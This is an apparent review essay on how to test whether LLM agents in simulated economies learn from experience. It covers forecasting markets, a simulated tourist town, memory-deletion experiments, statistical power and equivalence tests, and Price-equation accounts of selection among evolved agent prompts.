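With negative feedback, human participants typically reached equilibrium within ten periods. GPT-4 took 10 to 15 periods and GPT-3.5 about 25, with repeated swings above and below 60. With positive feedback, GPT-3.5's prices rose and fell in large, slow waves without settling at equilibrium. GPT-4's prices soon settled, but slightly above 60.

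A rule that never changes can also bring forecasts towards equilibrium much faster in the negative-feedback market than in the positive-feedback market. Suppose all six agents first forecast 100, then always forecast the midpoint between the last price and their own last forecast. Without noise, the first price in the negative-feedback market is 21.9, and the next forecast is 61, almost exactly at equilibrium. In the positive-feedback market, the first price is 98.1, the next forecast is 99, and forecasts are still above 91 after ten periods.

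del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call this midpoint rule "adaptation", following the usual economic term "adaptive expectations". It uses past outcomes, so it is learning in the weak sense, but the agent's method stays the same for the whole run.

The instructions also told agents which kind of market they were in, so the experiment changed both the price equation and the text that agents read before their first forecast. Testing all four combinations of description and equation would separate the two effects. If agents given the positive-feedback description kept following trends under the negative-feedback equation, they would be responding to the text. If they followed trends at first but stopped as prices swung back and forth, they would have learned from the market.

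### A tourist boom in a simulated town

Regmi and colleagues tested a much larger change by varying how many tourists visited their town of 100 agents. In separate two-week runs, tourists arrived at an average of 0.5, 2 or 6 per hour, with eight or nine runs at each rate. Money enters the town only with tourists or from a government account, and the program records every payment, so the total always balances. The town has 762 registered places, most of which have priced menus. Some agents own businesses and can set prices and pay wages.

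These are the average totals for the lowest and highest rates, with amounts of money in Nepalese rupees. The third row is a difference calculated from the published figures.

| | 0.5 arrivals an hour | 6 arrivals an hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Tourist spending | 87,639 | 1,133,633 | 12.9 |
| Revenue minus tourist spending | 201,731 | 203,374 | 1.01 |
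| Businesses that made a sale | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per business with sales | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages paid | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% | – |

A 12-fold rise in tourist arrivals raised revenue 4.62-fold, but the increase almost exactly equals the extra money tourists spent, as more of them bought things at prices already on the menus. The revenue figure is therefore not evidence that the agents responded to the boom.

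The agents could have responded through wages and prices, but neither changed detectably. Wages as a share of revenue fell from 90% at the lowest arrival rate to 20% at the highest. In a typical run, agents repriced only 11 to 13 of 3,981 menu items.

Regmi and colleagues point out that agents used the price-setting tool in only about 18 of roughly 28,000 tool calls per run, and that every menu started with default prices. They didn't separate these two explanations, and an owner who never thinks about prices would leave the same record as one who considers them every day but finds the default reasonable.

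Different experiments could tell these owners apart. A researcher could ask every owner to confirm or change each price once a week. If prices then rose with demand, the owners had been able to respond but hadn't thought to use the tool. A researcher could also start some runs with all menu prices doubled. If prices stayed doubled, the agents would be accepting whatever they were given, and a flat price in the original runs would be weak evidence of what they thought the price should be. Regmi and colleagues suggest a similar test for wages, reminding owners that they can raise pay when a shift sells out, but they haven't run it.

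The agents' attempts to socialise are better evidence of a failure to learn than the unchanged menus are, because they are harder to explain by a lack of attention. About 97% of invitations to talk failed, mostly because of a limit on simultaneous conversations. The program returned a readable error message explaining this limit, 3,894 times in one run. The agents used the tool constantly and got clear feedback, yet they showed no measurable shift away from it.

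### A random gift of cash

In another nine runs, the program gave 5,000 rupees to 20 randomly chosen agents at hour 24. The other 80 agents were the comparison group. Both groups lived in the same town with the same tourists and shops, so differences between runs couldn't affect the comparison.

The 20 agents who received the grant had started out an average of 5,229 rupees poorer than the comparison group. Regmi and colleagues report that the gap went from −5,229 to +5,023, but that would be a rise of twice the grant, so 5,023 must be the change in the gap. The recipients still held 99.8% of the grant after 60 hours and 96.7% at the end of the run, 311 hours after receiving it. By then they had spent 2,096 rupees each since the grant, against 1,896 in the comparison group. The extra 200 rupees is 4% of the grant and could be due to chance (p = 0.22).

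Regmi and colleagues call their agents savers, but the comparison with human households, which typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall, is not quite fair. Thirteen days is short compared with the three months over which a well-known study of the 2001 American tax rebates measured spending. The agents may also have had little to buy. The economic actions the paper names are buying food, setting a price, starting a shift and paying another agent, and an agent with more money doesn't need more meals.

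Saving the money could be a sensible choice, a habit of the model, or a result of the short list of actions. None of these would show whether the agents can learn. To test that, the researcher would have to make spending worthwhile, for example by letting agents buy equipment that raises their wages. The researcher could then randomly assign whether each agent's first purchase is profitable, and check whether agents with a profitable first purchase go on to buy more than the others.

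### Separating learning from a response to present conditions

Agents can respond to some market changes without any memory of the past. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* reports an experiment in which an asset's fundamental value shifted while LLM traders and random traders bought and sold it. Prices followed the fundamental value more closely as LLMs replaced random traders, because the LLMs placed orders that reduced the gap between price and value. If such orders close a fifth of the gap each period, about 11% of it remains after ten periods. A chart would show the market adjusting to new conditions, but traders who see the current gap can produce this pattern without remembering earlier trades.

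Changing the market usually changes both an agent's present conditions and the record it reads. To detect learning, the researcher has to make the present conditions the same again but keep the records different.

One way to test whether agents have learned is to reverse the change in the market. Suppose tourist arrivals go from low to high and back to low. An agent that responds only to present conditions will return to its earlier behaviour, but one that learned something during the boom may not, perhaps because it found that customers accept higher prices. Regmi and colleagues ran a shock of this kind, raising arrivals for 60 hours in the middle of a run, but they don't report its effect on prices or wages. The test would also need runs without a boom, since agents' behaviour might drift even without one.

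A hidden reversal is a stricter test because current conditions don't reveal it. Neuroscientists use this design with animals. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) describes data from nine mice choosing between two water spouts, only one of which gave water. Once a mouse had collected 75% of the available rewards over its last 15 choices, the experimenters switched which spout gave water. The mouse could detect the switch only from the results of its own choices.

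*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) gave a similar task to Centaur, a language model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments. One option paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 choices the researchers swapped the probabilities. On average, Centaur shifted only weakly away from the option that had become worse, and in some runs it didn't shift at all.

Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, simulated a market in which some customers' preferences change without notice. A single LLM merchant competes with three rule-based sellers for 24 customers. In every round it offers each customer one of 125 versions of a product at a price of its choice. It sees which offer won but never what customers want. Half the customers swap their preferences for two of the product's three features, each in a round drawn at random from rounds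 31 to 40. The other half keep theirs and serve as controls. The merchant's old notes about the customers who changed then become misleading, and it can correct them only by learning from wins and losses.

Some of the models that learned fastest before the swap adapted worst after it. GPT-5.3 and Opus 4.5 increased their share of customers by 46 and 40 percentage points over the first 30 rounds, but in the last ten rounds their shares were about 19 points below their earlier peaks. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered fastest.

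The 19-point loss may be partly an artefact, because it is measured from a peak, which includes good luck. If a merchant had a steady 70% chance of winning each customer, its best round out of 30 would be about 19 points above its average. If Ahmed and colleagues averaged ten runs before finding the peak, luck would add only about 6 points. Real wins are probably less random than this, which would make the effect of luck smaller. Luck also affects every model, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the loss. Calculating the same drop for the 12 control customers would show how much of the loss came from the swap.

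Ahmed and colleagues also ran two standard learning algorithms under the same conditions. One, Thompson sampling, earned $1,426 on average, beating nine of the 21 combinations of LLM and settings. This shows that an agent can do reasonably well in the market by learning from wins and losses alone.

An agent can pass one hidden reversal by following a simple rule, such as repeating a choice that won and changing one that lost. This is still learning from experience, but in the weak sense. Repeated reversals can show more. If an agent needs 12 rounds to adjust after the first reversal but only three after the fourth, it has probably changed how it responds to losses.

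A delayed test checks whether an experience still affects an agent's behaviour after its immediate consequences have passed. For example, one Gemini-3-Flash agent could spend 30 periods in a market with five Qwen agents, and another could spend them with copies of itself. The experimenter then holds the price at 60 for ten periods in both markets before raising it to 65. A rule that uses only the last few prices would give the same forecast in both. If only one market had a bubble in the first 30 periods, and the Gemini agent from that market follows the rise sooner, its earlier experience caused the difference.

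The researcher can also move agents to a new market. Tran and Yu did this by multiplying every price and cost by ten, which shouldn't affect how competitively the firms behave. One Qwen3-0.6B agent, trained against copies of itself, had learned to charge its cost plus half a unit, very close to the competitive price. It still added half a unit after the change, when the competitive markup was nearly five, so it had learned a fixed markup rather than how to find a good price.

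Success in a new market is harder to interpret, because the model may have been able to trade well there from the start. GPT-5.5, which Tran and Yu prompted but did not train, traded at almost exactly the competitive level both where its orders moved the price a lot and where they moved it little. A test should therefore compare the experienced agent with an inexperienced copy. In the forecasting market, raising the dividend from 3 to 4 would move the fundamental price to 80. If an agent with a record from the old market does better there than a copy without one, the record must have helped.

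## Does behaviour change when agents lose their memory?

The most direct way to test whether agents depend on experience is to delete their record of past events and change nothing else. Experimenters can't do this to people, but with a language model it takes only a small change to the code, because the program writes the whole relevant history into every prompt. *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) describes such prompts for agents that play cooperation games with their neighbours. In a = f(g, x, h), deletion removes the record h and keeps the goal g and the present conditions x. If the agent still acts as it did before, the record wasn't producing its behaviour.

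What a researcher measures depends on when the agents lose their memory. A researcher can copy a running market at round 20, as Tran and Yu did in their pricing game, delete the record in one copy and compare the agents' next actions. Each agent has the same cash and faces the same offers in both copies, so this comparison measures how memory affects a single decision. If the agents in one market have no memory from round 1, the two markets differ by round 20 in wealth and prices as well as in memory, so comparing them measures the total effect of memory on the market.

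### Altering the record instead of deleting it

Deletion also shortens the prompt and can remove facts that even a fixed rule needs. An agent that always continues the last price change needs two past prices, so it will behave differently without them although its method never changes. Other manipulations keep more of the prompt intact:

| What the researcher does | What stays the same | What a change in behaviour shows |
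|---|---|---|
| Deletes the record | Goal and present conditions | The agent uses something in the record |
| Shortens it to the last few rounds | Recent events | The agent uses older events |
| Shuffles the order of past rounds | Every event, and the prompt's length | The agent uses trends, or gives recent events more weight |
| Reports false payoffs | Past prices and actions | The agent uses its payoffs |
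| Substitutes another agent's record | Length, format and general market conditions | The agent uses something specific to its own past |

Shuffling the order of an agent's past prices can miss learning that doesn't depend on order. Suppose past prices were 60, 65, 70 and 75. An agent that repeats the last price change forecasts 80, but it forecasts 55 if the record lists the prices as 70, 60, 75 and 65. An agent that averages past prices also uses its experience, but it forecasts 67.5 in either order. The researcher must also renumber the rounds after shuffling, or the model can restore the original order.

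*How AI Agents Follow the Herd of AI?* (2025) comes close to this test. Its agents decided whether to join something that becomes more valuable as more agents join. When prices came in random order, participation failed to approach equilibrium, and the paper concludes that the order of the history matters, not just whether agents have one. But the experiment randomised the prices the agents actually faced, so the events changed along with the record of them. A true shuffle would keep the market the same and reorder only the history the agents read.

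Researchers can test whether an agent responds to its results by showing it false payoffs. Suppose a seller earned 40 cents a round at a price of $2 and 10 cents at $3, and the researcher swaps the two profits in its record. A seller that learns from its recorded profits will move to $3 and earn less, so a fall in its actual profits is evidence of learning. The false figures must not contradict anything else in the prompt. In the forecasting market of Saxena and colleagues, for example, the instructions include a table that converts errors into points, so an agent could work out its true earnings from its forecasts and the prices.

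A milder approach than removing memory is to describe the same results differently. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) varied whether agents in repeated routing games saw their payoffs or their regret, meaning how much more another choice would have earned. If behaviour differs when the events are the same, the agent is responding to the description.

Giving an agent another agent's history resembles a yoked control in psychology, in which one animal earns rewards by its actions and a second gets the same rewards at the same moments, whatever it does. But two copies of a language model with the same instructions differ only in their prompts, so swapping their records and cash just swaps the two agents. The control needs agents that differ in some other way, such as sellers with reservation prices of $1.00 and $1.75. If the $1.00 seller does equally well with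 the $1.75 seller's record, it was probably learning general facts about the market, such as which asks buyers accept.

### What agents can infer without a record

The consequences of past events often remain after an agent loses its memory. A shopkeeper with 40 unsold loaves can tell that demand was weak, and a trader whose cash has doubled can tell that something worked. A posted price still shows the owner's last decision, even if the owner has no record of making it.

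Li, Gao and colleagues (2023) removed the agents' quarterly written reflections from EconAgent, their household simulation. Inflation then came close to 15% in the first three years, which they took to show the importance of long-term perception. But the prompts still included facts about the previous month, so the experiment tested only the reflections. One sample prompt tells a professional athlete that wages and prices have fallen, that he spent $49,825.69 last month, and that he has $12,456.42 in savings. The evidence is one ten-year chart with no statistical test, from agents running GPT-3.5.

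The two forecasting studies have a similar leak. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues showed each agent its last one, three or five replies, including the reasoning it had written. Under both positive and negative feedback, GPT-4 markets settled when agents saw three or five replies but not when they saw only one. With negative feedback and only one reply, forecasts stayed so far from prices that the researchers couldn't estimate how strongly agents followed trends.

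Every agent saw all past prices and its own past forecasts, so a longer memory added only the agent's old reasoning. Seeing several earlier justifications may help an agent keep to a steady method, or the longer prompt may have some other effect. Replacing the old reasoning with unrelated text of the same length would help separate these explanations.

Saxena and colleagues repeated their single-model markets with memories of zero, two and four replies, using three models at three temperatures (which control how random the replies are). They report that their key results are robust. Gemini-3-Flash always forecast 60. OLMO-Instruct, a small model from the research institute Ai2, never produced a bubble, and Qwen3-14B produced one in 56 of its 58 runs. At the default temperature, Qwen's average peak price was about 955 with no memory, 919 with two replies and 949 with four.

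Memory may still have affected how the Qwen agents forecast. These are the shares of them that failed the test for unbiased forecasts:

| Temperature | No past replies | Two past replies | Four past replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 43% | 67% | 70% |
| 0.7 | 54% | 73% | 73% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 75% | 77% |

At every temperature, bias was least common among agents that couldn't see their earlier replies. Most of these figures come from four or five runs, and Saxena and colleagues don't test the difference, so it may be partly chance. But the difference is large, and a claim of robustness should mention it. It also suggests that rereading its own reasoning can make an agent's forecasts worse.

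The Gemini result is weak evidence about learning, because these agents' forecasts were already perfect and they had nothing to learn. Gemini-3-Flash is more interesting in a market with five Qwen agents, where it switched from forecasting 60 to following the trend. Saxena and colleagues tested memory only in single-model markets, and even there the agents with no memory still had the price table.

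### Memory, model and layout in the simulated town

Regmi and colleagues made three comparisons in their town of 100 agents, using pairs of runs matched by random seed. In six pairs, they removed the agents' tools for writing notes, searching them and reflecting. In nine pairs, they replaced the usual model, Qwen3.8-27B, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. In another six, they changed only the layout that assigns agents to places. They intended this last change as a placebo, to show how much the results vary when nothing important changes.

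The table gives the average change in each outcome, with its p-value in brackets. The Gini coefficient measures inequality. Action variety is the entropy of the agents' tool calls, which is higher when the agents spread their calls more evenly over the available tools.

| Outcome | Memory removed | Model replaced | New layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | +0.4% (0.562) | +5.8% (0.004) | +0.1% (1.000) |
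| Wealth-rank correlation | −0.1% (0.688) | −4.3% (0.004) | +0.2% (0.844) |
| Median wealth | −4.1% (0.156) | −22.9% (0.004) | −0.2% (0.688) |
| Agents that changed wealth fifth | −9.0% (0.562) | +62.4% (0.004) | −7.5% (0.688) |
| Action variety | −0.8% (0.438) | +5.6% (0.004) | −0.6% (0.844) |
| Number of tool calls | −5.3% (0.062) | +25.8% (0.004) | +9.0% (0.031) |
| Failure rate of economic actions | −4.4% (0.438) | +110.4% (0.004) | −15.5% (0.031) |
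| Failure rate of invitations to talk | −2.2% (0.031) | −2.8% (0.004) | −0.3% (0.688) |

Replacing the model changed all eight outcomes. According to the paper's abstract, deleting memory changed none of them detectably. That is true of the economic outcomes, but invitations to talk failed slightly less often without memory (p = 0.031). Regmi and colleagues suggest this is because agents without memory can't recall who recently declined. But forgetting refusals seems more likely to increase failures, since agents would repeat hopeless invitations. Chance is a plausible explanation. If the eight outcomes were independent and memory had no effect, at least one would have a p-value this low about 22% of the time.

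Removing memory cut total tool calls by 5.3%, mostly because the agents could no longer make memory calls. Agents with memory made 1,369 of these per run, or 4.9% of their roughly 28,000 calls. They used their notes little, making about one memory call per agent per day, counting writing, searching and reflecting together.

The placebo changed two outcomes, one more than removing memory did, although Regmi and colleagues describe its results as null. The layout may affect how agents use their tools. Either way, the runs differ enough from one another that a 5% change in tool calls would be hard to attribute to memory.

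Some of the 22.9% drop in median wealth after the switch to gpt-oss-20b could come from failed actions rather than different choices. Economic actions failed more than twice as often with the new model. It also needed a longer reply limit and a program to repair tool names, and 0.86% of its calls were still malformed.

Regmi and colleagues conclude that the model, not memory, drives behaviour. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes nearly the opposite, that whether an agent has memory often matters more than which model it uses. It cites a benchmark in which each session's work depends on earlier sessions. Agents that actively managed their memory completed over 80% of the tasks, compared with about 45% for agents that relied only on a long context.

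The two results are compatible because the environments differ in how useful memory is. An agent in the town can choose a meal by checking its wallet and the menu, so yesterday's notes would add little. The published comparison also uses runs without a tourist boom, so the agents had no large change to remember. The result is good evidence that these agents didn't need their notes for two ordinary weeks in this town. It is much weaker evidence about whether they could learn where past experience was useful, such as in a town where customers discover a shop's quality only after buying.

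### What a null result can support

The p-values in the table come from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For each pair of runs, the researcher subtracts one result from the other, ranks the differences by size, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If memory has no effect, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so with n pairs all 2^n patterns of signs are equally likely. The two most extreme patterns are all positive and all negative, which gives

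smallest possible two-sided p-value = 2 / 2^n

The smallest p-value the test can give is 0.0039 with nine pairs, 0.031 with six and 0.0625 with five. A test on five pairs therefore cannot be significant at the 5% level, however large the effect.

With six pairs, the second-smallest possible p-value is 4/64, or 0.0625, so the effect of removing memory could be statistically significant only if all six pairs moved in the same direction. Suppose the effect is strong enough to move 90% of pairs one way. The chance that all six move that way is 0.9^6, or 53%, so the test would miss the effect almost half the time.

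Testing eight outcomes makes the problem worse. The Bonferroni correction for multiple tests divides the 5% threshold by eight, giving 0.00625, which nine pairs can meet but six can't. The number of runs therefore partly explains why changing the model had a significant effect on every outcome, while removing memory had no significant effect on any. It isn't the full explanation, because all eight effects were larger when the model changed.

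To argue that memory has no meaningful effect, a researcher needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the researcher chooses the smallest effect that would matter and uses it as the margin in either direction. The data rule out effects that large if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

Median wealth in the town shows how much this can change the conclusion. It was 4.1% lower without memory, with a p-value of 0.156. Regmi and colleagues don't give the spread of the six differences, but a standard deviation of 6 percentage points would produce about the same p-value in an ordinary t-test. The 90% interval would then be

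−4.1 ± 2.015 × 6/√6 = −9.0% to +0.8%

With a margin of 5%, the result fails the equivalence test because losing memory might have reduced the typical agent's wealth by 9%. If memory truly had no effect, the test would need about 14 pairs to have an 80% chance of passing. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that their null result doesn't establish equivalence, and they have released the data from every run, so anyone can calculate the real interval.

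*Poker Arena* (2026) ran ten pairs of poker sessions with matching seeds to compare how three models played with and without a summary of an earlier tournament. With the summary, GPT averaged 115 more chips per session, Kimi 109 fewer and Claude 43 fewer, with p-values between 0.087 and 0.12. The paper calls these directions clean, but its figures imply a 95% interval for GPT of about −36 to +265 chips, so the summary could have helped a great deal or done slight harm. The average change across the three models was a loss of only 12 chips, which could hide large and opposite effects on individual models.

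Finding even the direction of memory's effect on behaviour requires matched runs with and without memory. *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (2026) describes a simulated society that ran for 52 weeks with memory off and no agent deaths, which shows that the simulation can run without memory. The paper itself says that any claim about how memory affects behaviour needs the matched comparison.

A null result also depends on which outcome the researcher measures. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) trained power-station agents, which are not described as language models, and then removed both their memory and their incentive to plan ahead. Their usual bids didn't fall systematically. But when the experimenters forced one agent to deviate from its usual bid, the others no longer punished it in two scenarios with low demand. Average bids alone would not have revealed this change.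 It can't be attributed to the loss of memory alone, because the agents lost their long-term incentives at the same time.

### When memory makes agents do worse

Memory can affect behaviour strongly without improving it. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models play four repeated games for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the agents could see from 0 to 80. Cooperation fell as the visible history grew longer in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the trust game, for example, Gemma-3-12B's cooperation rate fell from 51.2% with two visible rounds to 9.5% with 80, and its reward fell from 8.59 to 5.19.

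The choice of memory lengths can decide the result. In a public goods game, where players choose whether to contribute to a shared pot, GPT-OSS-120B behaved like this:

| Past rounds visible | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0% | 72.5% | 77.0% | 50.4% | 23.1% | 13.1% | 4.0% |

Letting agents see three rounds raised cooperation by 77 points, but cooperation differed by only 4 points between agents with no memory and those with the longest memory. A researcher who compared only the last two conditions might conclude that memory barely matters.

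Longer histories also mean longer prompts, which models may handle badly. To separate the effect of length from that of content, Liu and colleagues ran a false-history test. They kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced the older ones with invented records of both players cooperating. With 78 of the 80 rounds invented, cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, and it recovered less as they left more real rounds in place. This is strong evidence that the content of the record drove the decline. It doesn't show that the agents reasoned well about that content, because a model that tends to continue whatever pattern it reads would also cooperate more after 78 rounds of cooperation.

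Liu and colleagues also gave agents in the same game memories of different lengths. When a Llama-4-Scout agent that saw 80 rounds played the trust game against a copy that saw two, the agent with the longer memory cooperated 28 percentage points less. Because both agents played in the same game and kept the same partner, this comparison avoids the differences between runs that complicate the town's results. Changing one agent's memory can also change the outcome for others. In three-player public goods games, group welfare fell as long-memory agents replaced short-memory ones.

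## Is it the agents that adapt, or the make-up of the population?

A market's average performance can rise even if its agents have no memory, because selection can replace weak agents with copies of strong ones while every survivor behaves as before.

Long before language models existed, economists discussed how a population can adapt even if its members don't. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that competition can fill a market with profitable firms even if none of them seeks profit or knows its own costs. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and they seem to have planned ahead even though they were just lucky. If the petrol stations moved to another road, the pattern of travel would change without any traveller changing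 route.

In his more practical example, wages rise and every business owner tells a survey that the firm hasn't adjusted its workforce. Firms that already used less labour now have a cost advantage and are more likely to survive, so the average firm ends up using less labour even if every owner told the truth. Similarly, if LLM agents run the simulated firms, their written justifications could be accurate and still not explain why the population changed.

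Alchian himself stated limits to his argument. A firm survives by making a profit, which only requires it to be better than its actual competitors, so selection needn't lead to the best possible behaviour. Selection also works only on behaviour that some firm has tried. Alchian didn't deny that real firms pursue profit, and he discussed imitation and trial and error in part of the paper. *One analogy can hide another* (2009) reports that evolutionary economists value Alchian's paper for reviving their approach, while mainstream economists see it as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise profit.

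### Splitting a change into its parts

The Price equation, named after George Price, separates selection from other sources of change in a population's average. Let z be a trait such as accuracy. Let w be an agent's relative fitness, meaning the number of successors it has in the next round divided by the average number. The equation is

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + average of (w × Δz)

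where Δz is the average difference in the trait between an agent and its successors. The covariance is the part due to selection, and it is positive when agents with more of the trait have more successors. Biologists call the other part transmission. In simulations where agents survive from round to round, a survivor counts among its own successors, as in *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations*.

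Suppose ten agents have an accuracy of 0.9 and ten have an accuracy of 0.1, so the average is 0.5. The program removes five of the weaker agents and replaces them with exact copies of stronger ones. Fifteen agents now have an accuracy of 0.9 and five have 0.1, so the average is 0.7. The ten stronger agents have 15 successors between them, or 1.5 each on average, and the ten weaker agents have 0.5 each. Then

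Cov(w, z) = (10 × 1.5 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.5 × 0.1) / 20 − 0.5 = 0.2

The transmission part is zero, because every successor has the same accuracy as its predecessor. The whole rise of 0.2 is due to selection.

Transmission can include learning, but it also includes copying errors, so it helps to calculate them separately. Suppose that in the same example each of the 15 survivors also improves by 0.04, while clumsy rewriting gives the five copies an accuracy of 0.7 instead of 0.9:

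| Source of change | Calculation | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Cov(w, z) | +0.20 |
| Changes in the survivors | 15 × 0.04 / 20 | +0.03 |
| Differences between copies and parents | 5 × (−0.2) / 20 | −0.05 |
| Total | | +0.18 |

Only the +0.03 could be evidence that individual agents learned. A chart of average accuracy would show just the total.

The equation is an identity that follows from its definitions, as *Price's equation made clear* explains, so it can't predict what a population will do. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) reports that Nowak and Highfield dismiss the equation as a mere tautology, while Frank replies that this is a strength. Frank seems right here, since an accounting method should hold for any population. But the covariance also includes luck. If the program had picked the five agents to remove and the five to copy at random from the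 original twenty, the covariance would average zero, but in a single round it would typically be about 0.06 above or below zero. A researcher therefore needs to repeat the runs and compare them with runs in which survival is random.

### When a simulation only removes agents

Systems whose agents evolve are still rare, according to the survey by Han and colleagues. But selection can occur even if a simulation never copies agents. If the program removes five of the weaker agents in the example and doesn't replace them, the average accuracy of the remaining 15 is 9.5/15, or 0.63. The Price equation also attributes this entire rise of 0.13 to selection.

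Survivors can look successful even if they were never more skilled than the rest. Suppose every trader starts with $10, gains or loses $10 each round with equal probability, and leaves the market when its cash reaches zero. After ten rounds, about a quarter of the traders remain, with an average of about $41 each. The average across all the original traders, including the bankrupt ones, is still $10.

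Alchian used a similar example from the mathematician Émile Borel to show that a long life doesn't prove a firm is well run. A million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. Alchian wrote that around a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand. The chance that a pair is still playing after 2m tosses is about 1/√(πm), which gives 78 and 8 instead. Either way, we can't tell whether a 100-year-old firm was lucky without knowing how many firms started.

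Comparing the early and late results of only the agents that survived to the end removes the change in membership but creates a new error, because those agents were more likely to have had good luck early on. In the $10 example, every trader that lasted ten rounds must have won its first one, so the survivors averaged a profit of $10 in round 1, but they would average zero in round 11. They would appear to have got worse, and in a real simulation this effect could hide learning.

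With language models, the researcher can avoid both problems by saving each agent's full prompt, including its memory, in an early round and a late one. Both versions then attempt the same new tasks outside the market, several times each. If the late versions do better, the agents themselves changed. Saving the early versions of agents that later went bankrupt also lets the researcher find out how much the average rose because those agents left.

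### A market whose agents could not learn

Pilgrim and colleagues built a population in which individual learning was impossible. The agents had no memory, received no feedback, and didn't know that they were in a market or could go bankrupt. They all used the same model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with extended thinking switched off. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds, with ten runs for each of three conditions. In each round, every agent got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

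The agents differed only in their system prompts, the instructions that a model reads before each problem. All the prompts descended from two sentences telling the model that it worked for an arithmetic-answering service and should submit a number. To create a new agent, the program asked another copy of the model to rewrite an existing agent's prompt "with variation". Neither the original prompt nor this request mentioned the payment rule.

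Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, errors were free, but every token (a word or piece of a word) the agent wrote cost one unit. The program removed any agent whose balance fell below zero and replaced it with a rewritten copy of one of the five most profitable survivors. The neutral condition had no money. Each round, the program removed two agents at random and also chose the parents of their replacements at random.

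These rules put strong pressure on the agents. Where errors cost money, an agent needed 80% accuracy to break even, but the average agent began at 37%. An agent went bankrupt if its first three answers were wrong. Where tokens cost money, an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer, but the average agent began at 309.

The table gives averages over the ten runs. The p-values are for the difference between round 1 and round 25, corrected for the twelve tests in the paper.

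| | Errors fined | Tokens charged | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, round 1 to round 25 | 37% to 94% (p = 0.016) | 37% to 10% (p = 0.020) | 38% to 67% (p = 0.117) |
| Tokens per answer, round 1 to round 25 | 312 to 443 (p = 0.016) | 309 to 160 (p = 0.016) | 310 to 383 (p = 0.129) |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Original lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of agents in the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

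The surviving prompts suited each market. Where errors cost money, they included instructions to double-check calculations and work step by step. Where tokens cost money, one prompt began "You are a silent calculator" and another made silence mandatory. None of the agents knew that tokens cost money, so they were not skipping the work to save it, though the prompts alone might suggest that.

Past profits determine which prompts the population contains, so we could describe it as a single learner, but this would predict the wrong behaviour for individual agents. If the market suddenly switched from fining errors to charging for tokens, an agent writing 443 tokens per answer would keep doing so and lose 343 units a round, enough to bankrupt a new agent within three rounds. The population would adapt only as such agents failed, whereas agents that learned could change before they ran out of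 money.

### Why a non-significant change still matters

Accuracy in the neutral condition rose by 29 percentage points without any selection for accuracy. After correction, the p-value was 0.117, so Pilgrim and colleagues don't claim that this rise was real. They also say they can't rule out some bias in how the model rewrites prompts. A model asked to vary a short prompt about arithmetic may tend to add advice to work carefully, which would improve accuracy even without selection.

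Correcting for multiple tests makes real changes harder to detect. This is a disadvantage in a control condition, where the main danger is missing a bias. The rise in the neutral condition had a p-value of 0.039 before correction. With only ten runs, it would be unwise to treat that rise as zero.

Comparing the conditions in the last round gives a better estimate of the effect of selection. Accuracy was 94% where errors cost money and 67% in the neutral condition (p = 0.041), which suggests that selection contributed about 27 of the 57 points gained. This comparison controls for differences in difficulty between rounds, because matching runs used the same 25 problems in all three conditions.

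The 27-point estimate may be too low, because the neutral runs replaced agents more often. Each created about 48 rewritten prompts after the start, compared with about 19 in each run that fined errors. If the neutral rise came entirely from rewriting and was proportional to the number of rewrites, 19 rewrites would add about 11 points, and selection would account for the remaining 46 or so. The experiment is evidence that selection has an effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

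The neutral condition strengthens the result for the market that charged for tokens. The two conditions had almost the same turnover, but accuracy finished at 10% in the market and 67% in the neutral condition (p = 0.005). If rewriting was biased towards accuracy, selection had to overcome that bias. Pilgrim and colleagues can't attribute the longer answers in the market that fined errors to selection, because their final length of 443 tokens wasn't significantly different from the neutral condition's 383 (p = 0.212).

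Lineages also need to be compared with the neutral condition, where two-thirds of the original ones disappeared by chance alone, so a family tree with few survivors isn't evidence of selection. But eight of the ten populations that paid for tokens each descended from a single original agent, and none of the neutral populations did.

### A trait can change because it is linked to another

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, even though that market didn't penalise correct answers. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between average token use and average accuracy was 0.82. The correlation was about as high in the neutral condition (0.78), so selection didn't create it. The model does long multiplication better when it writes out the steps, and prompts that save tokens discourage it from doing so.

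The Price equation shows how selection on one trait affects the other. Suppose fitness depends on token use with a slope of β, and nothing else that affects fitness is related to accuracy. Then

Cov(w, accuracy) = β × Cov(tokens, accuracy)

When tokens cost money, β is negative. Since the covariance on the right is positive, accuracy falls. The correlation in this market is 0.81, so selection that lowers average token use by one standard deviation lowers accuracy by about 0.81 standard deviations. A researcher who saw accuracy fall steadily might look for a reward for inaccuracy, although none existed.

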